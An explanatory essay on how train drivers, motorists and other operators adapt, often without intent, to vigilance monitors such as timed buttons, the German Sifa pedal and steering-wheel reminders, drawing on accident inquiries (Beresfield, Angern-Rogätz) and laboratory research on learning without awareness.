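# How people adapt, often without intent, to the systems that monitor their attention

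## What attention monitors measure and how people adapt to them

An attention monitor is a device, program or procedure that checks whether a person is awake, attentive or following rules. Such monitors are used on train drivers, motorists whose cars steer themselves, students who sit exams at home and, more recently, people whose job is to approve what an AI system does. On 23 October 1997, near Beresfield, New South Wales, a loaded coal train with a working monitor passed a caution signal, then a stop signal, and hit the back of a standing train. In the 91 seconds between the two signals, someone in the cab twice pressed the button meant to show that the crew were alert.

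According to the official inquiry, the New South Wales Department of Transport's *Coal Train Collision*, the button ran on a timer. If nobody pressed it for 60 seconds, a light flashed. A bell rang 17 seconds later, and the brakes came on 17 seconds after that. The second press came 26 seconds after the first, before even the light was due. The investigators found no fault in the equipment. They thought the driver, short of sleep after a run of irregular shifts, had probably slipped into a state in which people carry on with simple, familiar tasks, such as pressing the button, but cannot respond quickly to anything more critical. Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000), in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives*, reviewed the same kind of device after the crash and concluded that a crew could operate it largely automatically, without conscious attention.

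Attention monitors record a proxy that is easier to detect than attention itself, and their designers infer attention from it. For example, a monitor may treat a button press as a sign that a driver is alert. Alert drivers usually do press the button, but a press shows alertness only if drivers who are not alert fail to press it. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) describe a general form of this problem, which economists know as Goodhart's law. They argue that basing rewards or selection on an imperfect proxy creates pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal, though it often fails only partly.

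### What monitors demand

Like the Beresfield button, the Automatic Warning System (AWS) on British trains requires a timed response, although its main purpose is to warn of signals. A minister says in Hansard (1991) that a horn sounds in the cab as the train approaches any signal at double yellow, yellow or red, and that the brakes apply automatically unless the driver silences the horn by pressing a button within three seconds.

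A driver has to keep holding down a dead man's handle. Mok, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, describes the British driver safety device as either a switch of this sort or a button with a one-minute delay, and calls both passive. Holding the handle down is good evidence that the driver has not collapsed, but poor evidence that the driver is paying attention, because people can do it while thinking about something else.

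Camera-based monitors require a certain gaze or posture. Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, describe systems that track the head, eyelids and pupils to estimate where a person is looking and how much of the time their eyes are closed. These measures are closer to attention than a button press is, but each step is an inference that can fail. When the team tested one such camera on nine train drivers in a simulator, it tracked pupils poorly for more than half of every driver's session. Even perfect gaze tracking can miss distraction. Halin and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, report from earlier work that drivers whose minds are elsewhere tend to look more than usual at the centre of the road and less at their mirrors and speedometer, so a monitor that only counted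 time with eyes on the road could score them as better drivers.

In a planted test, a supervisor slips a known item, such as an image of a weapon, into an operator's normal work to see whether the operator catches it. An automatic response is less likely to pass, because the right answer depends on what is in front of the person. But the test covers only the moments when a planted item appears, and only the kinds of item that somebody thought to plant. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Vigilance* (2011) also advises against fake targets in industrial inspection, because they lead inspectors to catch a larger share of targets but raise more false alarms, and the share of faulty goods among those they let through does not necessarily fall.

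Last, some monitors require only a recorded approval, either a signature or a click that lets an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) go ahead with an action. The record is the same whether the person read carefully for a minute or only glanced.

### How a warning trains an operator

Most timed monitors give a warning. In a train cab, the warning is an unpleasant horn, and the train will brake unless the driver presses a button, which silences the horn at once. This teaches the driver to press through negative reinforcement, in which an action becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. Pressing works whether or not the driver looks at the signal, and the train brakes if the driver looks but forgets to press. Over thousands of repetitions, the habit of pressing grows stronger whether or not the driver's attention returns, and conditioning experiments suggest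 that people can learn this way without noticing.

Designers have good reason to use a sudden loud sound. It draws attention, and the driver probably does look up the first few times. But nothing in the system ensures that the driver will keep looking up when pressing the control.

With practice, drivers can start pressing the button before the warning sounds. McLeod, Walker and Mills examined a small sample of train recorder data in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, and found that on 7 of 11 occasions the driver was already operating the button before the horn sounded. When drivers did wait for the horn, they took 0.60 seconds on average to respond. McLeod and colleagues think the drivers who pressed early had spotted the AWS magnet on the track ahead, which means they were looking out of the window. So although an early press doesn't show that the driver heard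 the horn, it doesn't necessarily mean the driver wasn't paying attention.

David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, said in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if a system trains drivers to think "that paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that. His remark followed a study in which people new to Tesla's Autopilot became quicker at answering its reminders over a month and spent more of the time around the reminders disengaged.

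A driver can comply fully with an attention monitor while rarely watching the road. Suppose a car requires a nudge of the wheel every 30 seconds, and a driver looks up from a phone, nudges the wheel, watches the road for 5 seconds and returns to the phone. The log shows 100% compliance, but the driver has watched the road for about 17% of the time, or ten minutes in an hour. At 100 km/h, the car travels almost 700 metres during each 25-second gap. Cutting the interval to 10 seconds would raise the share to 50%, but only if the driver still watched the road for 5 seconds with each nudge. Once the driver nudges the wheel automatically, without looking up, attention can fall to zero at any interval.

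Practice also makes a passed check weaker evidence of attention. Suppose an operator is attentive 80% of the time and answers 99% of checks when attentive. As a newcomer, the operator answers only 20% of the checks that arrive while their mind is wandering, so a pass indicates attention with a probability of about 95%. If practice raises that 20% to 95%, the overall pass rate rises from 83% to 98%, which looks like improvement. But the probability that a pass indicates attention falls to about 81%, barely above the 80% someone could have guessed without a monitor.

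### Effects that look similar

Adaptation without intent is an unplanned change in an operator's behaviour that makes a monitor easier to satisfy. Circumvention is deliberately defeating a monitor. The same button press can be either, and one can turn into the other. For example, a driver may fall into a rhythm of pressing the button without meaning to, notice that it satisfies the monitor, and keep it up on purpose.

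Habituation is a weakening reaction to a signal that is repeated often. A driver who has habituated to a horn responds late or not at all, and the brakes come on, whereas a driver who has adapted responds promptly. The two can coexist, since a horn may no longer alarm a driver but still trigger the press.

Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is observed. Hospital hand-hygiene audits show it clearly. In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) used dispensers that logged every use in a German intensive-care unit. On ten mornings, a student also openly watched staff in two of the rooms and saw them clean their hands on 70% of the occasions when the rules required it. The researchers estimated everyday adherence at about 53%, based on the lower dispenser counts on mornings without the student. Their published averages, 3.9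 uses per patient per hour with the student and 2.6 without, differ by a third, which would put everyday adherence nearer 47%. Use fell back to its old level as soon as the student left. A study in São Paulo, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, found a similar gap, with 64.7% adherence with human observers and 40.3% without, although the lower figure came from monitoring around the clock.

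Staff in hand-hygiene audits often know that they are changing their behavior because they are being observed. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs*, one auditor describes a nurse who told colleagues that observers were around and that they should wash their hands. While this reactivity lasts, staff do clean their hands. People who adapt to an attention monitor, however, can keep producing the signal it measures after they have stopped paying attention.

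Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period, typically declines even when no monitor is present. Research on it began with British airborne radar observers who missed submarines in the Second World War. When the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested people on a simulated display, their detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The decline did not occur in an experiment where people had practised spotting the targets until the task became automatic. It seems likely, though this is an extrapolation, that pressing a button also stays steady once it is automatic, so people on a long shift would keep pressing it even as their vigilance declined.

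Over-trust in automation means relying on a system for more than it can do. The trust is in the machine that the operator supervises, so it can arise even when nothing monitors the operator's attention. In an IIHS study, 29 volunteers spent four weeks driving a Volvo with partial automation, which controls steering and speed but which the driver must keep supervising. IIHS reports that they ate, groomed or used electronics more often with the system on than off. Two of the study's three groups did so more in the second half of the month, which IIHS interprets as growing boldness or complacency. The third group did not, but it was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

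An attention monitor can miss over-trust because a driver who relies too much on the automation may still be looking straight ahead. The test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) put 106 drivers in highly reliable automated cars. After half an hour, the car in front pulled aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 crashed while looking at the object. They apparently expected the car to deal with it, and had not learned any trick for satisfying the reminders. They did not understand that they needed to act, which a monitor cannot measure from gaze or hand position.

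### Three questions to ask of each case

Three questions help distinguish unintentional adaptation from similar behaviour: whether the operator passed the check while inattentive, whether this increased with exposure to the monitor, and whether the operator was unaware of it.

Answering the first question requires evidence of attention other than the monitor's own log, such as a brain recording, a camera or a missed signal. At Beresfield, the missed signal is fairly convincing evidence that the answer is yes, although the log could not show which button presses were the driver's and which were made by the assistant in the other seat. Answering the second question requires measurements of the same people over time, or at least a comparison of new and experienced users, and accident inquiries almost never have either. The Beresfield crew had worked together for five or six years, but nobody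 knows how they used the button in their first month.

The third question is the hardest to settle, partly because "unaware" can mean several things. A driver may not notice the press, or may know about it but not realise that they no longer look at the signal as part of the routine. Both cases look the same as deliberate circumvention in a log, which records the press but not the reason for it.

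Asking operators what happened helps less than one would hope. The Beresfield crew remembered almost nothing of the approach, which fits an automatic response, but both had jumped from a moving locomotive and the investigators attributed the gaps in memory to their injuries. Operators who do remember may fear for their jobs, and a lapse can be easier to admit than a decision. Surveys can only count the automatic responses that drivers noticed. When McLeod and colleagues asked 277 British train drivers whether they had ever cancelled an AWS warning "automatically", 155 (56%) said yes. They must all have noticed at some point, if only a moment later. Drivers who never noticed would have answered no, although their cases matter most for this question.

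Investigators therefore tend to infer unawareness from the surrounding events. In 1984, neither the AWS nor the dead man's handle stopped a train before a collision near Wembley Central in London. The official report, as the railway-forum user eastwestdivide transcribes it, called it "entirely possible" that the driver had cancelled the warnings and kept holding the handle down without realising it. The report cites other rare but well-documented cases of drivers who cancelled warnings in this way and passed signals at danger, mostly while following another train through a series of caution signals. These cases make the explanation plausible, but it is still a judgement, because nobody measured the driver's state of mind.

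## Laboratory evidence that people can learn a response without noticing

Accident investigators can only guess whether a driver noticed pressing a button, but laboratory researchers can reward a movement too small for anyone to feel and then ask people what they think happened. Hefferline, Keenan and Harford (1959) did this with a twitch of the left thumb in *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects*.

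### The thumb-twitch experiment

Each participant listened to music through earphones, with electrodes on the left hand, while an experimenter watched a meter that showed the amplified voltage from the hand muscles. He first chose a size of twitch, between one and three millionths of a volt, that the participant made no more than once every minute or two. After a ten-minute baseline, he added an unpleasantly loud hum to the music. Whenever he saw a twitch of the chosen size, he pressed a key that silenced the hum for 15 seconds or, if it was already silent, delayed its return by 15 seconds. At the starting rate of twitching, the hum would have been off for at most a quarter of the time, but a twitch at least every 15 seconds would have kept it off.

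This phase lasted an hour, with a short break. The hum then played continuously for ten minutes, and twitching had no effect. The session ended with ten minutes of music alone. Twenty-four adults took part, but equipment failures, electrical interference and fidgeting ruined half the records. The remaining twelve formed four groups of three.

| What the researchers told the group | What happened |
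|---|---|
| The study was about how noise affects body tension, and they only had to listen | All three twitched more and more often |
| An invisibly small movement would stop or delay the noise, and they should find it and use it | All three twitched more often, although two soon gave up searching |
| The movement was a tiny twitch of the left thumb | One learned; the other two made so many deliberate twitches that the small ones had little chance to occur |
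| The same, with a meter showing them their own twitches for the first half hour | All three learned, and they earned far more quiet than the other groups, even after the meter was gone |

In interviews afterwards, the people who had only listened still believed they had no control over the noise, and they seemed astounded to learn that they did. One person who had searched for the movement claimed to have found it, and said it involved subtly rowing with both hands, wriggling both ankles, shifting the jaw slightly to the left, breathing out, and then waiting.

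This experiment is the closest laboratory model of satisfying a monitor without knowing it. The hum corresponds to the horn in a train cab, the twitch to the button press, and the 15 seconds of quiet to the timer that restarts after each press. As with the timer at Beresfield, responding before the warning also worked. But a button press is a large movement that drivers can see and feel, and they have been told what it does. The experiment suggests that relief from a noise can strengthen a response that a person doesn't notice. It can't show how often drivers press the button without noticing.

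The experiment was also very small. Only three of the participants were both uninformed and not looking for anything. There was also no comparison group that heard the hum come and go regardless of their twitches, which matters because a loud hum might make anyone tense. *Control of Myoelectrical Responses Through Reinforcement* (Laurenti-Lions, Gallego and colleagues, 1985) returned to the experiment and found that the reported increases were within the range that occurs without reinforcement. However, Laurenti-Lions and colleagues did get a real increase in their own experiment.

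Other researchers had some success with similar methods. Hefferline and Keenan (1963), in *Amplitude-Induction Gradient of a Small-Scale (Covert) Operant*, trained the twitch in four adults who did not notice it, using money as the reward instead of relief from noise. Sasmor (1966), in *Operant conditioning of a small-scale muscle response*, rewarded ten people with the movement of a pointer, and they too learned without knowing which response had earned it. Sasmor also found that people's twitch rate could rise when they merely watched a pointer that moved regardless of what they did, so an increase alone does not prove learning.

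Some behaviour analysts still treat the 1959 result as decisive. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a 2025 essay from ABAI, an association of behaviour analysts, calls it proof of learning without awareness "beyond any reasonable doubt" and argues that cognitive psychologists ignored it. The essay also wrongly says that all four groups performed similarly. Knowing about the thumb hindered two people, and seeing a meter helped three others a great deal.

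### Plural nouns and a conditioned interviewer

Most early work on this question used speech. Greenspoon (1955), in *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds*, asked people to say whatever words came to mind, and murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun. They said more plural nouns than a control group. Greenspoon interviewed them briefly, left out anyone who had connected the murmur with plurals, and took the rest to be unaware of the connection.

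*Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* describes how psychology students at Harvard repeated the procedure on fellow students. Plural nouns increased in 13 of 14 people. At the end, 12 of the 14 mentioned the experimenter's murmur or other signal. Six of them named the right class of words, two came close, and four did not name it. In a second experiment, the experimenters rewarded words about travel or living things. Of 15 people, 13 noticed the signal, but only three of those could name the class exactly, and five more came close. One participant explained, "I knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them."

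That person was simply cooperating. But speech changed about as much in the people who had noticed nothing as in those who had noticed, which is hard to explain if awareness caused all of the change.

A simple interview can also miss what people know. In 1961 the psychologist Don Dulany showed that people in Greenspoon's task were following their own rule of staying within one category of meaning. Someone who heard a murmur after saying "emeralds" would go on to "rubies", and so produce another plural. These people knew what they were doing, but an interviewer who asked about plurals would have recorded them as unaware. When Leftwich, Nawas and Siegel (1969) ran a verbal-conditioning experiment, only the participants who were aware of the rule improved. That result doesn't show whether the awareness or the improvement came first. Page (1969), discussing similar results on attitudes, pointed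 out that people might work out the rule because their responses had already changed.

In 1969 Rosenfeld and Baer found a way to stop participants from treating the session as a puzzle. They told an interviewer that he was the experimenter and that his job was to reinforce a certain movement in the person he was interviewing. The interviewee was in fact the experimenter, and used that movement to reward the interviewer for choosing one of two verbal prompts. The interviewee reversed the interviewer's preference seven times. Although he was questioned often, the interviewer showed no sign of knowing that his own behaviour was changing, and he had irrelevant theories about why his reinforcement worked only some of the time. The effect did not appear reliably in everyone.

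### The sceptics' case

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed research on conditioning, reaction times and the learning of artificial grammars, and concluded that none of it had satisfactorily established unconscious learning. They proposed two criteria for tests of awareness. Under the information criterion, the test must cover what people actually learned. Greenspoon's interview fails, on Dulany's evidence, because its questions were about plurals when people had learned to stay within a category. Under the sensitivity criterion, the test must pick up all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the measure of learning does. Open questions usually fall short, because people can recognise things they can't recall unprompted.

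Researchers can't avoid the difficulty by asking during the experiment, since questions draw attention to what people are supposed not to notice. In one experiment that Shanks and St. John describe, participants seemed aware of 18% of the links between pairs of pictures when researchers questioned them only afterwards, but of 77% when researchers also questioned them during the experiment.

The criteria are demanding, but an experiment could meet them. In a 1992 study by Peter Lovibond, one picture came before an electric shock and another did not. Participants continuously moved a pointer to show how strongly they expected a shock. Some showed no sign, with the pointer or in a later interview, of knowing which picture came before the shock, and their skin responses to the two pictures did not show learning either. If their skin had reacted more to the picture that came before the shock,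 Shanks and St. John would have accepted this as unconscious learning.

The thumb-twitch experiment meets this standard less well. Participants could have learned that holding the arm a certain way seemed to bring quiet, and this posture could have made twitches more likely. Those who had only listened were astonished, which counts against this explanation. But an interview might miss a vague hunch, and the published account doesn't describe a more sensitive test.

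Defenders of unconscious learning reply that sensitive tests may count unconscious knowledge as conscious, because people who guess well on a recognition test may be using knowledge they aren't aware of. Shanks and St. John concede that this could happen, but argue that without such tests only verbal reports remain, and those are too insensitive to show that awareness was absent. Much of the dispute is about how to measure awareness, because no available test measures only conscious knowledge.

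Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015) added a statistical argument in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*. They reviewed 73 articles on a visual search task in which people look for a letter T among Ls and get faster at the displays that repeat, as some do. People are then tested on whether they can recognise the repeated displays. If their scores don't differ significantly from chance, researchers usually conclude that the learning was unconscious.

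Of 181 such tests of awareness, 78.5% found no significant awareness, but 21.5% did, when chance alone should produce about 5%. For the 96 results with enough detail to pool, the average effect was 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37), where zero would mean no awareness. With the median sample of 16 people, a study has only about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and it would need 84 people to have an 80% chance. Even the nonsignificant results showed an average effect of 0.16 when Vadillo and colleagues pooled them.

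Leaving out the participants who show awareness, as Greenspoon did, doesn't solve the problem. Vadillo and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation in which a single memory of strength *s* drives both measures:

- speed advantage in milliseconds = 100*s* + 30*e*
- awareness score = 0.3*s* + *e*

Here *s* averages 1, and *e* is random noise, drawn separately for each measure. The awareness score is therefore mostly noise, and many simulated people score zero or less by chance. Those people still show a speed advantage of about 70 milliseconds, compared with 100 for the whole group. A researcher would mistake them for unconscious learners, although the same memory produces both their speed and their awareness.

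These numbers show that many claims of unawareness rest on weak tests, but not that everyone was aware. When Vadillo and colleagues tested which hypothesis each of the 96 results supported, most gave some support for no awareness, though never strong support, while some strongly supported awareness. A small average effect is also possible when people know very little. In another of their simulations, people who recognised just two of twelve repeated displays and guessed the rest produced an effect of 0.44. Later evidence points the same way but doesn't settle the question. *Global Repetition Influences Contextual Cueing* pooled data from 83 participants, who said they recognised 58.4% of repeated displays and 50.3% of new ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. *Unconscious or underpowered?* describes similarly weak tests of awareness in research on a different visual attention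 task.

Recent conditioning experiments have mostly supported sceptics of unconscious learning. In *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) failed to replicate a well-known experiment in which people had appeared to learn from cues too brief to see, and reported evidence that unconscious learning was absent. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) had already concluded that people need to be aware to learn in this way. *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, which used a loud noise as the unpleasant event, found no evidence that people learned what predicted the noise unless they were aware of the link.

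None of these experiments repeats Hefferline's. Skora's participants could not see the cue, whereas Hefferline's heard the hum but did not notice their own movement. An operator facing a monitor is more like Hefferline's participants, because alarms are loud but the operator may not notice their own response. Repeating the thumb-twitch experiment with a large sample and a sensitive test of awareness would be more informative.

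### Without intent and without awareness

People learn without intent when they learn something they did not set out to learn, and without awareness when they also fail to notice what they are learning, such as the movement they make or the relief it brings. The visual search experiments are good evidence of learning without intent. Participants were only trying to find the T, and nobody told them that displays would repeat, yet they got faster at the repeated ones in the great majority of experiments. Vadillo and colleagues call this effect highly robust and dispute only whether people were unaware of what they had learned.

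Timing can improve in the same way. In *Fast implicit and slow explicit learning of temporal context* (2025), people tried to press a button at the right moment while puffs of air trained them to blink. Their blinks were almost always timed more precisely than their deliberate presses.

People could therefore adapt without intent even if unconscious learning did not exist. A driver can know that pressing a button silences the horn without ever having decided to stop looking at the signal. The dispute over unconscious learning matters more when investigators ask whether an operator was unaware. Shanks and St. John accept that people often learn things they can't put into words, so a driver who can't describe a habit in an interview may still have some awareness of it.

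Operators usually learn consciously what a monitor requires, because somebody tells them. With practice, they may stop noticing individual responses, such as silencing a horn or, like some German train drivers, pressing a pedal in a steady rhythm. The British drivers who told McLeod and colleagues that they had cancelled warnings "automatically" had all known from the start what the button was for.

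Some laboratory evidence also suggests that people need less awareness to carry out a task than to learn it. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on animal sentience, describes former opioid addicts who pressed a lever for doses of morphine that they said were too small to feel. In another experiment, people gripped a handle harder when a picture of a larger sum of money appeared too briefly for them to see. Both groups had been told what to do, and nobody knows whether they could have learned it from those rewards alone.

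## German train drivers and the vigilance pedal

German train drivers use a timed monitor much like the button at Beresfield. It is called the *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung* ("safety driving circuit"), or Sifa, and is usually a foot pedal with a few hand-operated buttons elsewhere in the cab. It has been compulsory on leading vehicles in Germany since 1967, according to *Safety drive circuit*, a page by the railway enthusiasts Eisenbahnfreunde Berlin. Between 1977 and 1990, University of Marburg researchers published brain-wave recordings of people operating the Sifa.

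### The 35-second cycle

The driver holds the pedal down with a foot and must release it briefly every so often. According to *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983), a lamp lights after 30 seconds without a release, a horn sounds at 32.5 seconds, and the emergency brakes come on at 35 seconds. A release at any point before then starts a new cycle, whether or not the driver has waited for a warning. The brakes also come on if the pedal stays up for more than 5 seconds.

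The pre-war version of the Sifa worked like a dead man's handle. Gandolfo (2025), in *Sicherheitsgerichtete Entwicklung und Sicherheitsnachweis eines bahntechnischen SIL3-Systems am Beispiel einer Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, explains that it never required the driver to release the control, and so gave no reliable protection if the driver could no longer act. The train would stop if the driver collapsed and let go, but not if the driver slumped onto the control. The modern Sifa is still good at stopping the train in both cases. At 160 km/h, a train would travel about 220 metres before braking if the driver's foot slipped off the pedal, and about 1.6 kilometres if it stayed on.

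According to Peter and colleagues, the German Federal Railway regarded correct operation of the Sifa as a guarantee that the driver was alert and ready to act. The researchers doubted this because the Sifa is very unlike a vigilance test. Mackworth's observers had to catch faint signals at unpredictable moments, whereas the Sifa's prompts come at a fixed time and its horn is hard to miss.

### Rhythms in the cab

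In the group's first report, *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* (1977), Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues suggested that after years of practice drivers might operate the device correctly even when their vigilance was low and their driving had suffered. Drivers on an electric locomotive released the pedal rhythmically, without waiting for the lamp.

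Most drivers preferred to release the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds, and each kept a fairly steady rhythm even while concentrating on driving. A driver who releases it every 15 seconds does so 240 times an hour, twice as often as the timer requires. That driver could slow to half the usual pace before the lamp came on, so drowsiness would have to disrupt the rhythm badly to trigger it.

The researchers also interviewed about 50 drivers. All of them described a training effect. After a couple of days they were operating the Sifa "instinctively", and after several months it was "second nature". They said deep sleep at the controls was rare but drowsiness was fairly frequent. Some described drivers who were snoring, or whose eyes had closed and heads had dropped, but who still released the pedal a few times without prompting before the horn first sounded.

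These interviews were informal, and the researchers pressed less when a driver seemed to regard the subject as taboo, so drivers probably underreported drowsiness. Because people seldom hear themselves snore, the stories about snoring are presumably about colleagues.

A 1972 report for the transport ministry, based on a very large sample of drivers, had found that horn warnings were not very frequent and emergency stops extremely rare. Together with the interviews, this suggests that the Sifa seldom detected drowsiness, rather than that drivers were nearly always alert. Drivers said that emergency stops happened mostly during slow running and shunting, when it was harder to attend to the pedal. A busy driver may therefore be more likely to fail the check than a drowsy one on a long, empty line.

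Technical problems and a lack of support from the railway authorities kept the team from recording brain waves on a moving locomotive, so they put a simulated Sifa in a car. People drove it at night on monotonous routes while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The recordings and the length of their blinks showed spells of low vigilance, and an observer and a camera documented a marked decline in their driving, but they still operated the Sifa satisfactorily. This was the most realistic of the Marburg tests of drowsiness, because the drivers had a road to watch and an observer could see how well they drove. It also complicates the idea that practice makes it possible to operate the Sifa while drowsy, because even people with no training on the device managed it.

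### Light sleep between releases

For closer control, the team moved to a dark, silent chamber. Participants first watched uneventful video recordings and tried to tell them apart, which accustomed them to the pedal and began to lower their vigilance. Then they closed their eyes, and their only task was to operate a real Sifa pedal, connected to a simulator of the 35-second cycle and an original horn at 85 decibels. The session lasted 160 minutes. Electrodes recorded eye movements, heartbeat and the brain's electrical activity at the scalp (EEG).

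When people are awake with their eyes closed, the EEG usually shows alpha waves, at 8 to 13 cycles per second. As they become drowsy, slower theta waves, at 3 to 7 cycles, replace the alpha waves, and light sleep adds short bursts called sleep spindles. One participant's recording had long stretches of slow waves, indicating states from deep drowsiness to light sleep. Even so, this person released the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds and received no warnings.

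In another recording, a participant stayed in light sleep while the lamp was lit for 2.5 seconds, which they may not have seen through closed eyelids, and into the start of the horn. The horn then triggered an arousal, with fast beta waves (14 to 30 cycles per second) followed by alpha waves. At other times the same participant released the pedal without a prompt, and almost the same EEG sequence began shortly before the release.

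Participants woke briefly to release the pedal, rather than releasing it in their sleep, and often fell asleep again within seconds. A release is therefore decent evidence that a driver is awake at that moment, but poor evidence that the driver will stay awake until the next one. A train at 100 km/h covers more than 400 metres in 15 seconds, which is enough to pass a signal.

The 1983 recordings were only samples, and Peter and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from them. In particular, the team had not yet studied the effect of training.

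### Train drivers against truck drivers

In 1990 the group published a comparison to fill that gap. Twelve train drivers who knew the Sifa well and twelve truck drivers with no training on it operated the device under extreme monotony.

| | 12 train drivers | 12 truck drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Reached light sleep at least once | 9 | 4 |
| Horn warnings while slightly drowsy | More | Fewer |
| Horn warnings once slow theta waves appeared | Fewer | More |
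| Horn warnings per occurrence of light sleep | Fewer | More |
| Failures that would have triggered the emergency brakes | 0 | 3 |

The train drivers lost alertness more often and more deeply, yet they operated the pedal better. A difference this large in warnings per episode of light sleep would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The train drivers received more warnings than the other group while slightly drowsy, but fewer once they were close to sleep. This is perhaps the best evidence for a learned skill, because it fits people who have learned to operate the pedal while nearly asleep. If the drivers had just been more conscientious, or keener to do well at their own job, they should have received fewer warnings at every level of alertness.

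However, the groups were small. If train drivers and truck drivers were equally likely to fall asleep, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as nine against four about one time in ten. Even if three different truck drivers made the three failures, chance would put all three in the same group about one time in five. The result on warnings is stronger, but the truck drivers' figure for light sleep is based on only four people, because the other eight never reached that stage.

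The groups also differed by occupation. Truck drivers were a sensible choice because they too spend long hours on monotonous routes, but they may have differed from the train drivers in age, shift patterns or lack of sleep, as well as in their experience of the pedal. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers would have to take people who had never used a Sifa, train a randomly chosen half for some months, and then test everyone. The novelty of the task might also explain why fewer truck drivers fell asleep, since an unfamiliar pedal and a loud horn would help keep most people awake.

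### A learned burst of arousal

Peter and colleagues proposed that drivers learn a pattern of arousal as well as a foot movement. The horn and the threat of an emergency stop are both unpleasant, and a driver avoids them by waking in time to release the pedal. Over many repetitions, conditioning might produce bursts of arousal timed to the pedal cycle, each just long enough for the driver to make a simple movement. Waking would then postpone the horn, as a twitch of the thumb postponed the noise in Hefferline's experiment.

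Heart recordings are consistent with this. The 1990 work included a detailed analysis of seven experienced train drivers, whose heart rates rose when they released the pedal after a phase of light sleep. The rise was greater than the task required, and it peaked after the release, when it was no longer useful. The researchers concluded that the strain of monotonous work comes from the effort of repeatedly regaining enough alertness to perform the task, not from the monotony itself. Professional experience did not reduce this strain.

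But the recordings could have a simpler explanation. People on the edge of sleep drift between being more and less alert anyway, and a practised driver might release the pedal whenever a natural arousal came along. The driver would have learned only the foot movement, but brain activity and heart rate would still rise around each release. The arousals keep time with the Sifa cycle, but this is weak evidence that they are learned, because each release restarts the cycle, so it follows the driver's own rhythm. One way to separate the two explanations would be to shorten the timer to ten seconds and let drivers practise. The arousals should gradually speed up to match the new timer only if they are learned.

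The results have limited bearing on trains because the researchers built the chamber to make people drowsy. Participants sat in silence with their eyes closed, while a driver sits in a noisy cab and has to look for signals. The researchers left out simulated driving because they could not have told whether participants were putting their effort into the driving or the pedal, so they did not measure how many signals a driver would miss between releases. They judged from the EEG that participants had sunk to a level of alertness at which they were extremely unlikely to react properly to anything unexpected. That is plausible, but the one stimulus they used, the horn, woke people up. The experiments show that people can alternate between light sleep and correct operation of the pedal, but not how often train drivers do it.

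The brief arousals might even help. A driver who wakes briefly every 15 seconds probably sleeps less deeply than one who is undisturbed, and may glance at the track before falling asleep again. Testing the same people in the chamber with and without the pedal would show how much it helps. Besides straining the heart, using the pedal is hard on the rest of the body. Older drivers complained of backache and leg pain after long trips, and some blamed varicose veins on years of operating the Sifa.

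### The collision at Angern-Rogätz

A German accident shows how little a driver may notice while still operating the pedal. Just before midnight on 27 June 2014, a freight train travelling from Hamburg to Hof came to a stop on a gradient beyond Angern-Rogätz station. According to the official report, the Eisenbahn-Unfalluntersuchungsstelle des Bundes' *Untersuchungsbericht Zugkollision, 28.06.2014, Angern-Rogätz* (2016), the train had coasted without power for 22.4 kilometres, slowing all the way. After 22 seconds it began to roll backwards, and about 1.75 kilometres later it hit a standing freight train at roughly 30 km/h. The driver of the standing train jumped off before the impact and suffered minor injuries.

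The driver of the first train had operated the Sifa at regular intervals, and it never applied the brakes. Assuming the train gathered speed steadily, it rolled backwards for about seven minutes, in which time the driver would have had to release the Sifa a dozen times. The investigators concluded that he had not noticed the train slowing down, stopping or rolling backwards. After the accident, as he walked past the derailed wagons, he suggested that the signaller had moved a set of points underneath his train.

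The driver had been drinking, so the accident is weak evidence about the effects of drowsiness or long practice. The Eisenbahn-Unfalluntersuchungsstelle des Bundes also says that he was able to hear the warning tone and react to it, so he may have released the pedal partly in response to the tone and not only from habit. He declined to give the police a statement, and the investigators inferred what he had noticed. Their inference is hard to avoid, since an attentive driver would have braked. American investigators have reached similar conclusions about sleepy engineers who reset their locomotive alerters.

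### What drivers learned and what they noticed

In the chamber and the car, people passed the check during periods when they were inattentive or asleep much of the time, though in the chamber they were briefly awake when they released the pedal.

There is fairly good but indirect evidence that drivers get better at satisfying the Sifa without attention as they use it more. Drivers said that operating the pedal became easier over days and months, and the 1990 comparison found that experienced users coped better near sleep. But it compared different people rather than following the same drivers from their first week. Practice may help, but it isn't essential, since untrained people in the car also managed while drowsy.

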